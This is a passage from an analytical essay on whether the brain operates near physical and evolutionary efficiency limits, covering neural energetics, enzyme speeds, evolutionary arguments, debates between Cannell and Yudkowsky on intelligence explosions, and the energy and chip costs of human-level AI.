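Nerve fibres that fire at low rates can carry the same information in less space and with less energy. A fibre's diameter rises in proportion to its firing rate, so its volume and energy supply rise with the square of the rate. Two fibres firing at half the rate of one fast fibre each need a quarter of its volume, so together they take up half the space. They also carry more information than the fast fibre, because spikes are more informative when they are rare. This may be why the human eye sends its roughly 10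 million bits per second down about a million fibres, at ten bits per second each.

Sterling and Laughlin add that insects and mammals follow the same rules after half a billion years of separate evolution. If each lineage had settled for whatever worked, the two would probably have drifted further apart. *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?* (Laughlin, 2014), the abstract of a talk, traces the constraints on neurons to cell biology and communications theory. This suggests that the constraints from communications theory would also apply to a machine, which has no cells but still has to send messages. Short copper wires save energy just as short nerve fibers do.

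Saving energy also means giving up some performance. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an experiment on the synapse that passes signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The natural current at this synapse transmits the most information per unit of energy, but a larger current would transmit more information in total. An engineer with plenty of electricity could reasonably choose the larger current.

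Research from 2026 is divided on how much room evolution left for improvement. In May, AIRCAS's *In Vitro Biological Neuronal Networks Offer Blueprint for Low-Power, High-Speed AI Computing* (2026) reported that regular electrical stimulation made networks of cultured neurons communicate about 1.79 times faster without using more energy. This suggests that neurons can be improved, though neurons in a dish lack the inputs they would have in a brain and may start further from their best performance.

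In June 2026, Ma and Guo concluded in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that evolution has brought the brain almost to its limit, at 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. In a commentary, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Wang (2026) called the work pioneering. The count of operations behind the figure is doubtful, and using the figure as evidence about evolution is also a problem because Ma and Guo built their model by arranging neurons to use as little energy as possible. The model therefore assumes the efficiency it appears to reveal. They also estimated the brain's computing power by a second method, which gave 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations per second instead of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ and would put the brain at 4.6 times the limit. They call their estimate of the limit a rough reference.

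### Slow enzymes and inefficient leaves

Some enzymes work nearly as fast as physics allows. An enzyme can't process molecules faster than they drift into it, which limits kcat/KM, a measure of roughly how fast the enzyme works when its raw material is scarce. BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit* puts the limit at 10⁸ to 10⁹ M⁻¹s⁻¹. *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane* (Juretić and Bruvo Mađarić, 2026) mentions enzymes close to this limit in both bacteria and humans.

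Enzymes that come close to the ceiling are exceptions. In *The moderately efficient enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found a typical efficiency (kcat/KM) of about 10⁵, a thousand to ten thousand times below the ceiling. Even with unlimited raw material, a typical enzyme carries out about ten reactions a second. The theoretical maximum is 1 to 10 million reactions a second, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

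Part of the reason is chemical, since small or oily molecules give an enzyme little to bind to. But Bar-Even and colleagues also found that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes things like pigments and toxins, are about 30 times slower than those in central metabolism, which supplies energy and basic materials. Once an enzyme is fast enough that something else limits the process, more speed brings almost no benefit, so selection stops improving the enzyme. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* gives the same explanation and concludes that researchers can often breed faster enzymes in the laboratory.

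Photosynthesis is another case where engineers have done better. Over a year, a field of crops typically stores about 1% of the sunlight that falls on it, and even in theory most crops could store no more than about 5%. Commercial solar panels turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. This comparison slightly favors the panel, because a leaf makes fuel that can be stored. But a 22% efficient panel powering equipment that splits water with 70% efficiency would still store about 15% of the sunlight as hydrogen. Unlike a panel, though, a leaf also builds and repairs itself.

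The first step of photosynthesis is close to perfect in dim light, when nearly every photon that chlorophyll absorbs sets an electron moving. The leaf loses more at a later step, where the enzyme rubisco captures carbon dioxide. Rubisco catalyzes only a few reactions a second, and in many plants about a fifth of them capture oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. This error did no harm when rubisco evolved, because the air held almost no oxygen. Two billion years of selection since then have reduced the error but not eliminated it. Some biologists think that rubisco is now close to the best compromise between speed and accuracy that its inherited chemistry allows.

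### Old functions and recent ones

Yudkowsky expects evolution to have optimised old biological functions better than recent ones, which would make human reasoning one of the body's least optimised functions. The evidence only partly supports this.

Age alone can't explain how well a biological system performs. ATP synthase, the ribosome and rubisco are all billions of years old, but the first two are efficient and rubisco is slow. DNA copying is about as old as protein synthesis but six times further from its limit. Nerve impulses evolved before the ancestors of squid and mice diverged, so they are equally old in both, but the squid's waste far more energy.

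How much an animal or cell stands to gain explains these differences better. Cells use far more energy making proteins than copying DNA, so greater efficiency in making proteins saves more energy. A mouse's relay neuron fires all day, so it gains more from efficiency than the neuron a squid uses for its rare escapes. Central metabolism is probably older on average than secondary metabolism, but it also handles far more material, which may explain why its enzymes are faster. Functions that are both old and heavily used are good candidates for near-perfection, while old functions that are lightly used may have stayed mediocre because improving them brought little benefit.

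This suggests that some parts of the brain are closer to the best possible design than others. Ion channels, synapses and the rules for saving wire are old, and every thought depends on them, so there has been ample time and selection pressure to refine them. Sterling and Laughlin note that every part of a mouse's brain has a counterpart in a monkey's and a human's. Abstract reasoning, however, is probably less than a few million years old, and writing and mathematics are only a few thousand. At 25 years per generation, 5,000 years is 200 generations, far too few for evolution to adapt the brain to algebra.

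Timing also suggests that human intelligence is below the limit of what evolution could reach. People built a technological civilisation very soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to. If intelligence was still rising when they became able to do this, humans are likely to be not far above the minimum required. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum that evolution could reach. Yudkowsky's expectation is therefore reasonable when applied to reasoning ability, but it gives no grounds for thinking that synapses are badly made.

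### Brains that stopped growing

In an online discussion, Cannell pointed out that very large brains evolved separately in apes, whales and elephants. By his figures, all three lineages reached 100 to 200 billion neurons and then stopped. He inferred that such brains have a best size, beyond which growth does more harm than good, mainly because signals take too long to cross them.

Better counts make the agreement look less striking. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including 16 billion in the cortex, the part most involved in reasoning. An African elephant has about 257 billion, but only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, and nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. One species of pilot whale has about 37 billion in its cortex alone. Cortical counts differ more than sixfold across the three lineages, so they did not stop at a common number.

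It is also unclear whether they all stopped. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over the last two or three million years, and growth could resume after a pause of a few hundred thousand years. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so our brains are unlikely to be the largest a human-like body can support.

Food is the most familiar of several obstacles to the growth of animal brains. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and an infant's uses close to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Karbowski reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Doubling the neurons would therefore raise an adult's food needs by about a fifth and an infant's by about half. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, conclude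 that each species strikes its own balance between complex behavior and saving energy, and that humans favor complex behavior. Because this balance depends on how a species lives, it is poor evidence for a limit on thought.

Birth is another obstacle to larger brains in some species. A human baby's head barely fits through the mother's pelvis, even though most of the brain's growth comes after birth. Whales have only remnants of a pelvis, so it can't be what limits their brain size.

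Slow nerve fibres affect all three lineages, which makes them the best support for Cannell's explanation. In fibres with an insulating sheath, signal speed is roughly proportional to the fibre's diameter. If a brain became twice as wide, each long fibre would have to be twice as thick for its signals to arrive as quickly as before. Each fibre would then have eight times the volume, but so would the brain, so it would have room for only as many long fibres as before. It could fit in more only by making them thinner and accepting delays. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* similarly concludes that brains probably have to sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

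A machine with electrical or optical wires would face this problem only at a much larger size. The fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, while a signal at half the speed of light travels 150 kilometres. A machine that thought at human pace could therefore be as big as a large city before its signal delays matched a brain's. Power and cooling would limit its size long before that, but those limits depend more on money and engineering than on the nature of minds.

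The brains of large mammals do not pack neurons as tightly as biology allows. Parrots and songbirds fit about twice as many neurons into each gram of brain as monkeys do, probably because a heavy brain is a greater burden in flight. Crows, whose brains weigh around ten grams, can match apes on some tests of planning. Large-brained mammals are therefore evidence of how hard it is to enlarge a mammal's brain, but not of how large a mind anyone could build.

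### Why evolution has not done it already

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned these considerations into a general test in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which is about drugs, implants and genetic changes that might improve people. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if a change would be such an improvement, humans have not already evolved it. *Evolution heuristic* adds that a proposal with no answer faces a presumption against it. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), connects the feeling that it is arrogant to improve on nature with the sound observation that meddling with a complex system one does not understand often backfires.

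Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to why evolution has not already produced a better design. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* quotes their descriptions of two, "changed tradeoffs" and "value discordance". Tradeoffs change when a system that evolved in one environment has to work in another. For example, storing fat easily was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when it is plentiful. Values are discordant when people want something that selection does not reward, such as a long and healthy old age after their children have grown up. The third is that evolution was unable to reach the better design, because the materials were unavailable, every small step towards it made things worse, or there has not been enough time.

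In the 1990s, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to intelligence and proposed "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. The law is that any simple change that greatly raises human intelligence must have been a net disadvantage in evolution, because otherwise a mutation would have produced it and spread.

A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which could change into three others, so there are about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. A newborn carries about 70 new ones. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, a common estimate for the effective size of early human populations, any particular change would turn up roughly once in 13,000 generations, or 320,000 years.

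A new mutation that gives its carrier a 1% advantage dies out by chance about 98 times in 100, so it would need to appear about 50 times, over about 16 million years, to become established. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only 6 or 7 million years ago, so a useful change that depended on one particular DNA letter could easily be missing from our genome. A change that needed two particular letters to mutate in the same newborn would appear less than once in a trillion generations, unless one of the two mutations had already spread for some other reason.

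The law is much stronger for changes that many different mutations could cause. Thousands of genes affect brain size, so slightly larger brains must have appeared constantly. If they did not spread, they were probably not worth the extra food or the added risk at birth. So the law gives good reason to doubt that a pill could make everyone a genius by raising the level of one chemical, but much less reason to doubt a design that needs many coordinated changes.

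Both the challenge and the law are easy to answer for most proposed thinking machines. A machine does not have to fit through a pelvis, grow from a single cell or keep working at every stage of its growth. It can use more energy than a hunter-gatherer could have obtained from food, which changes the tradeoff between performance and energy. Its designers may want proofs and medicines, whereas natural selection favored traits that left more surviving children. They can also use metal wires, and they can discard a bad design and start again. The warning about meddling mostly doesn't apply, because building a new machine does not disturb an old one. What counts as "simple" also differs, since doubling the number of processors is one of the simplest changes an engineer can make to a computer, while doubling a brain would involve the skull, the blood supply and the diet.

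The challenge is hardest to answer for a machine meant to outperform the brain with the same kind of components. Suppose someone proposed a network of slow, wet, body-temperature components that did a brain's work on one watt. Evolution has refined such components for hundreds of millions of years, animals have always needed to save food, and mammalian nerve impulses already use close to the minimum energy for their type. The proposer would need to name a change that evolution could not have made. A faster ion channel would not be enough, but a different way of organising the computation might be, since two neurons in separate parts of the brain cannot easily swap places one small mutation at a time.

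## Whether better ways of thinking remain to be found

The energy a machine uses for each operation does not determine how many operations it needs. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, a computer can add them one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions. It can also add one to a million, multiply the result by a million and halve it, which takes three operations. An ordinary chip that uses the short method will use less energy than a chip 100,000 times as efficient that uses the long one.

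Even if Cannell is right that neurons are about as efficient as conventional components can be, the brain might still run poor algorithms on them. Yudkowsky notes that in computer chess, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer do better than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, although chip-makers have put in far more effort than chess programmers. It is harder to establish whether general thinking has as much room for better software.

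### The 1998 debate

In 1998 a group of scientists and futurists debated Vinge's prediction of a "singularity", a point at which superhuman intelligence would change the world faster than people could follow. Max More expected progress to slow at the human level. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anyone much smarter, so he saw no reason to expect an AI of the same ability to do better. He also argued that extra speed would not help much, because a community of researchers can match one fast thinker by dividing up the work. He thought very large gains in intelligence might take decades or even centuries.

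The economist Robin Hanson added that improvements get harder once the easy ones have been made. Engineers had used better and better computers to design chips for decades, yet chips had not started to improve any faster.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and this might not be an accident. If AIs are going to stall somewhere, human level is a reasonable guess, because every known thinker has stopped there. Yudkowsky's own Algernon's law also supported this guess.

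His best reason for doubting it was that human intelligence did not come from the process he was predicting, in which an AI would rewrite its own program and each improvement would help it find the next. Genes set up the growth process that wires a human brain, and being clever does not make anyone better at that wiring. Human intelligence could have levelled off because this growth process reached its limits, in which case we could not infer where a self-improving program would stop. This is a good answer to the argument from human similarity, but it gives no reason to think that a program would get further.

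Yudkowsky also pointed out that a human-level AI would still be a computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess machine Deep Blue built into his mind, letting him check a million positions in a fraction of a second whenever he wondered about a move. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, as people have for shapes. An AI that matched people at everything they do well would then be ahead of them overall.

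Whether a self-improving program kept improving would depend on its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the amount of hardware it has, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from that hardware, and intelligence determines how far it can raise its own efficiency. As in Yudkowsky's later comparison with a nuclear pile, progress dies out if each gain leads to a smaller one, though the program could still improve a lot first. If each gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the gains add up to ten times the first, compared with twice the first if each is half as large.

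The amount of hardware could therefore determine where an AI stalls. Suppose the first human-level AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power because its code is wasteful. Once it becomes as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to think as well as before, and can use the rest to get smarter. But if the first human-level AI starts out on a tenth of the brain's power and can't get more, it might stay at that level for years. Yudkowsky thought this could last ten years at most. He expected the worst stall to come earlier, before a program understood its own architecture, but called this "just a guess".

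He also claimed that human intelligence is easy to enhance by devoting more neurons to a particular mental ability. He thought this very likely, but admitted that the claim rested on personal observation and would be hard to prove.

### What larger brains and gifted people show

The evidence for that last claim is weak. Yudkowsky later cited a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and intelligence. Brain size typically varies by about a tenth from person to person, so a brain that is 10% larger goes with an IQ four or five points higher. Size probably doesn't cause all of that difference, since good childhood nutrition could raise both brain size and IQ. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a correlation of 0.4 from brain-imaging studies, but even that would account for only 16% of the variation in intelligence.

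Some people already have brains 25% larger than average, so enlarging a brain by that much can't be enough for superintelligence. Great ability also doesn't seem to need a huge brain. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person of his time, but there is no sign that his brain was even twice the average size.

The fossil record is better evidence for the value of extra neurons. Yudkowsky considers a mutation that lets a brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would need less food. But our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold over about five million years, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The record is also evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware,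 since a factor of four was enough to get from an ape-like mind to ours.

This evidence covers brains only up to the human level. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of a larger brain may have levelled off after that point, but evolution favours larger brains only if they lead to more surviving children. Von Neumann had only one child, so a brain like his could be very good at science without becoming more common.

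Differences between people are also a poor guide to how hard it would be to design a better mind. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's work, because nearly all the design work is already done. Building a first car from nothing would take far longer, even to reach a modest speed. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the cleverest people may have copies of the same design with fewer faults. Repairing every fault might then produce someone cleverer than von Neumann without any new idea about how to think, but further repair could not improve the design after that.

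Sotala uses differences between people more narrowly, to check whether extra ability stops being useful near the top of the human range. A 50-year American study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% did. The share who gained tenure at a leading American university rose from 0.4% in the lowest quarter to 3% in the highest.

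More ability clearly continues to help, although these figures may exaggerate how much. Tenured posts are scarce, so a candidate only slightly better than the rest can win one. Gifted children may also get better teaching and more encouragement. Still, there is no sign in the figures that human ability is close to a level where more of it would be useless.

### A general learner or a recent design

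Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about the brain's software as well as its hardware. Cannell thinks the brain is a universal learning machine. In his view, evolution gave it a simple, general learning method that is close to the best possible, and it acquires most of its abilities through experience.

The size of the genome supports part of this view. Its 3 billion letters hold about 6 billion bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than 10,000 for every bit. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so the brain's wiring must depend on general rules of growth and on learning. Experiments on ferrets also suggest that the same brain tissue can learn very different tasks. Researchers at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally processes sound. That region developed cells tuned to the angles of lines, as the visual region does, and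 the animals could see with it.

These findings are evidence that the brain's learning method is general, but a general method can still be a bad one. The main reason to think the brain's method is also near-optimal is that nobody has built a better one. Language models need far more text than a person does, and probably more computation. But AI research is only about 70 years old, so its failure to beat the brain so far is modest evidence that the brain's method is near-optimal.

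Yudkowsky argues that people think badly in ways a better design would avoid. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Most also fail a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but usually only about one person in ten gets it right. Yudkowsky considers this poor performance for a brain with 10¹⁴ processing elements.

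Someone who shares Cannell's view could reply that the puzzle tests what people have learned rather than how well they learn. Most people do solve it when the rule is about drinking ages and the cards show drinks and ages. But the logic is the same in both versions, so an ideal learner who understood one should recognise it in the other. The puzzle therefore seems to reveal a weakness in how people learn, though it doesn't show how much a better method would gain.

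How well a brain thinks also depends on the methods it has learned. Multiplying with Roman numerals was so awkward that people generally used a counting board. With the numerals we use now, children can do it on paper, though the brain has not changed. People could have used this better way of thinking about numbers tens of thousands of years before anyone found it, and it would be surprising if there were no more to find. Cannell's claim that the brain is efficient explicitly excludes such methods, so the brain could be a near-optimal learner that has not yet learned the best ways to think.

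The human lead over other animals might have come from a change that can happen only once. Yudkowsky considers whether people reached the Moon mainly because language lets them build on one another's knowledge. Going from no sharing to a little could matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing, in which case no later improvement would bring such a large gain. He replies that human communication may still be very poor compared with what is possible. A civilization of thousands of Einsteins who could copy skills directly into one another's minds would share knowledge much better than ours does. The printing press also brought large gains long after people had language and writing, which is hard to explain if the benefits of sharing came all at once.

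### An estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI software could improve. They measure progress in "effective compute", so an algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

They estimate that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. They compare this with the training of GPT-6, which was still a future OpenAI model when they wrote in February 2025. If the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times as much as a person uses. Assuming that each FLOP is as useful in the model as in the brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

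Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and their study material could be much better. The brain's algorithms have to work within biological constraints, and evolution found them by blind search. The researchers estimate that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. They estimate that the remaining gains from chips are roughly half as many orders of magnitude. If software kept improving about threefold a year, which is Epoch's estimate for language models, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years.

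The GPT-6 figure now looks too high. OpenAI has since released models under that name, but AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that trend continued, the largest runs of 2026 would have used a few times 10²⁷ FLOP, 20 to 50 times less than Davidson and colleagues assumed. That would cut the first step from five orders of magnitude to about three and a half, and the midpoint from 13 to between 11 and 12. A one-gigawatt data centre of current chips would need about four months at full speed to perform the 10²⁹ FLOP they assumed, and longer in practice.

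Comparing a model with one person also has problems, because a language model learns dozens of languages and parts of every profession. If its training were equivalent to the education of a thousand specialists, the gap in efficiency would shrink by three orders of magnitude. The estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning is uncertain too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* allows up to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the cortex, which would raise that estimate to 10²⁶ FLOP and shrink the gap by another two orders of magnitude.

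The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are even more speculative. The table shows how much computation a human-level mind would need to learn everything an adult knows if those orders of magnitude applied to it.

| Improvement on the brain | Computation needed | Time a brain takes to do that much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 10²⁰ FLOP | 28 hours |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10 seconds |
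| 12 orders of magnitude | 10¹² FLOP | a thousandth of a second |

Even the smallest improvement would require fitting an upbringing and an education into little more than a day of thinking. The larger ones are hard to believe, at least for minds at our level, though a much larger mind might have more waste to remove. The first step, catching up with the brain, has the best support because the brain shows that such learning is possible. But if models already learn a thousand times as much as a person, they may already have made most of that improvement.

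### Searching and predicting

Some limits may remain however much algorithms improve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's arguments that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. His objections include diminishing returns, limits to intelligence itself and computational complexity (how much work a problem requires).

Chess shows how quickly the work of looking ahead can grow. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the number of positions by 35 × 35, or 1,225. A computer that runs a thousand times faster can therefore search barely one move further for each side in the same time. Mathematicians have proved that when chess is generalized to boards of any size, no method can avoid exponential growth in the hardest cases.

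Few problems require the best possible answer in the hardest case. A standard shortcut in chess programs skips moves that cannot affect the result, and at best it lets a program look twice as far ahead with the same effort. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it had learned which moves were worth considering. Exponential growth in the work required makes brute force a poor way to get smarter, but it is a much weaker objection to getting smarter through better judgement about where to search.

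A different objection is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Sotala attributes this view to Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016). Looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities, and small errors in the starting data grow with time. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Even for a superhuman forecaster, halving the initial error would then extend the forecast by only two days, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about 20.

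Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are near them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Contestants gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the EU, and the organisers scored them on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where answering 50% every time scores 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the rest. By the end of the second year, the best forecasters had reached 0.07, about the score for always giving 81% to the outcome that happened.

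These "superforecasters" predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on the task, so they probably didn't consider vastly more possibilities. Luck may have helped them into the top group in the first year, but it can't easily explain why they improved in the second.

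Choosing the right factors seems to matter more than having a lot of them. Sotala describes a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. People can usually follow about three such factors through six steps in their heads. A machine could follow many more, write the whole model down and correct it when a forecast failed. Better tools can also make a subject more predictable, as modern meteorology did with the weather.

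The contest is good evidence that most people are well below the limit, but weaker evidence of how far a machine could surpass the best of them. The accuracy of even good political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, so there may be little to gain at that range. Unpredictability matters much less in mathematics or programming, where the rules are fixed. A mind that can act also does not always need long forecasts, because it can watch what happens and adjust.

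Some critics say an AI would also have to learn slowly, because knowledge comes from interacting with the world. Sotala replies that much of the feedback is already recorded. Serious chess players spend more time predicting the moves in grandmasters' published games than playing opponents, and an AI could study recorded conversations in much the same way. It would still need experiments to learn facts nobody has recorded.

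### Faster or more intelligent

A mind could also get faster without getting better at thinking. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. If a mind and everything around it sped up together, nobody inside would notice. A mind that sped up alone would have more time to think before each decision, which would often help but would not necessarily make it more intelligent. Hanson reports in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster, but was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall.

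Whether intelligence has a maximum depends partly on how one measures it. Hutter and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the average reward the agent earns there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it would need infinite computation.

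This ceiling follows from the definition and doesn't show how close humans are to it. It also depends on the programming language used to measure K, because changing the language can make a simple environment look complicated. A small difference in score could matter a great deal if it came from the few environments that people care about.

There is a more direct argument that human thinking is already the highest kind. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can do what a computer does. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable. Greater minds would then differ from ours only in speed and memory.

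Yudkowsky answers that simulating a thought is different from having it. Given unlimited time and paper, someone who could never understand linear algebra might simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, step by step, but they still would not understand linear algebra. The time needed also makes the equivalence useless in practice. At one operation per second, simulating one second of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 32 million years. If a mind can do in a second what would take a person that long, it makes little difference whether we call it faster or more intelligent.

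*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a process of self-improvement could level off well below the highest intelligence that physics and mathematics allow, or run into a cap on how quickly it can improve. It also raises the question of whether every intelligence explosion must end at the same level. If they can end at different levels, More's bottleneck could be real for minds that evolved as ours did, while a machine that started from a different design could stall above or below our level.

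## Whether a superhuman mind needs to be more efficient than a brain

A machine can be much bigger than a skull and draw far more power than a body, so it could outperform a brain without being more efficient. Cannell accepts this claim, which is claim C. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he called it obvious that AIs will become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster on much more power. He and his critics disagree about how much power such minds would need and how quickly anyone could build them.

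### Jets, birds and factories

Efficiency is some output divided by some input, so a design that is the best possible by one measure can be poor by another. A commenter called Vaniver put a comparison between birds and jets to Cannell, and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* records the argument that followed. A bird flies further than a jet on the same number of calories, but the jet is faster, carries hundreds of people, and runs on fuel cheap enough to burn in quantity. Another commenter suggested counting the number of brain-size intelligences produced per year. People do badly on that measure because raising a new adult takes about two decades.

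Habryka, who proposed the factory-sized brain, added that humanity uses very little of its energy for thinking. At 20 watts each, eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the world's total energy use at about 20 terawatts, so brains account for less than 1% of it. The average person's share is 2.5 kilowatts, over a hundred times what their brain uses.

Steven Byrnes argued that claim C would hold even if a builder had only brain tissue to work with. In the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thread, he imagined warehouses holding millions of brains in vats, tended by remote-controlled robots. Each brain could be larger than any a person could carry, with coolant at 1 °C instead of warm blood. Cannell objected that these brains would take too long to train, since they would learn no faster than people. Slow training is a good reason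 to prefer chips, but it does not affect the point about size.

### What a thousandfold penalty costs

Byrnes imagined a machine with human-level abilities that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. He noted that this was well below his local minimum wage, and asked why anyone should care about the difference in power.

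A realistic estimate is that today's chips are a thousand times less energy-efficient than a brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that AI hardware achieves about 10¹² FLOP per joule in real use, after allowing for memory access, cooling and idle time. It estimates that the human cortex achieves 50 to 5,000 times as much per joule. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the paper's central estimate, a machine would need 10 kilowatts to match it.

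The chips cost much more than the electricity. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that an H100, then NVIDIA's leading AI chip, sold for about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A 20-kilowatt machine would contain about 29 of them, costing roughly $860,000, or nearly $20 for every hour of a five-year life. With electricity, which is less than a tenth of the total, the machine would cost about $22 an hour, not counting the building and the network. That is still affordable for skilled work, especially from a machine that can run around the clock.

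The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly thought that $2,000 a year was a trivial amount to spend on electricity for an AI agent with human-level abilities. At the same price, that would run a 2.3-kilowatt machine around the clock. Cannell agreed that energy would not be an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI. But he maintained that it would be for a superintelligence able to overpower humanity, because such a system would need more intelligence than all of humanity, and so a great deal of computation.

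Memory is a harder requirement than arithmetic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that a brain stores about 10 terabytes, while a leading chip of 2023 held 100 gigabytes. A brain-sized network would have needed a hundred of those chips just to hold its weights. NVIDIA's 2026 chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes, so 35 would be enough, and they could read their entire memory 67 times a second. NVIDIA's figures for a whole site imply 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 35 chips would draw about 88 kilowatts and use $9 of electricity an hour. Several copies of the same mind could share the chips, because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it for many copies at once.

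### Enough power, and enough chips

Cannell replied to Byrnes that the world produces less than five terawatts, which could power only 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. He described this as all the world's energy, but five terawatts is closer to its electricity supply. The total energy supply is 20 terawatts, which would power a billion such minds if all of it could be used.

Even 250 million minds would far outnumber the world's roughly ten million full-time researchers. Matching those researchers one for one would take 200 gigawatts, or 4% of Cannell's five terawatts. That is about four times what all the world's data centres drew on average in 2024, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and nearly twice the projection it cites for 2030. It would be an enormous construction project, but the world's energy supply does not rule it out.

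Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity, because solar panels are much easier to make than chips. Cannell agreed that chip production was "by far the current bottleneck". When Habryka suggested that the output of a single power plant could run a mind capable of overpowering humanity, Cannell called the idea "wildly ridiculous". He said a one-gigawatt data centre would hold about a million GPUs (the graphics chips used for AI) and cost over $100 billion. Nobody could build it, he said, unless NVIDIA's output grew about tenfold.

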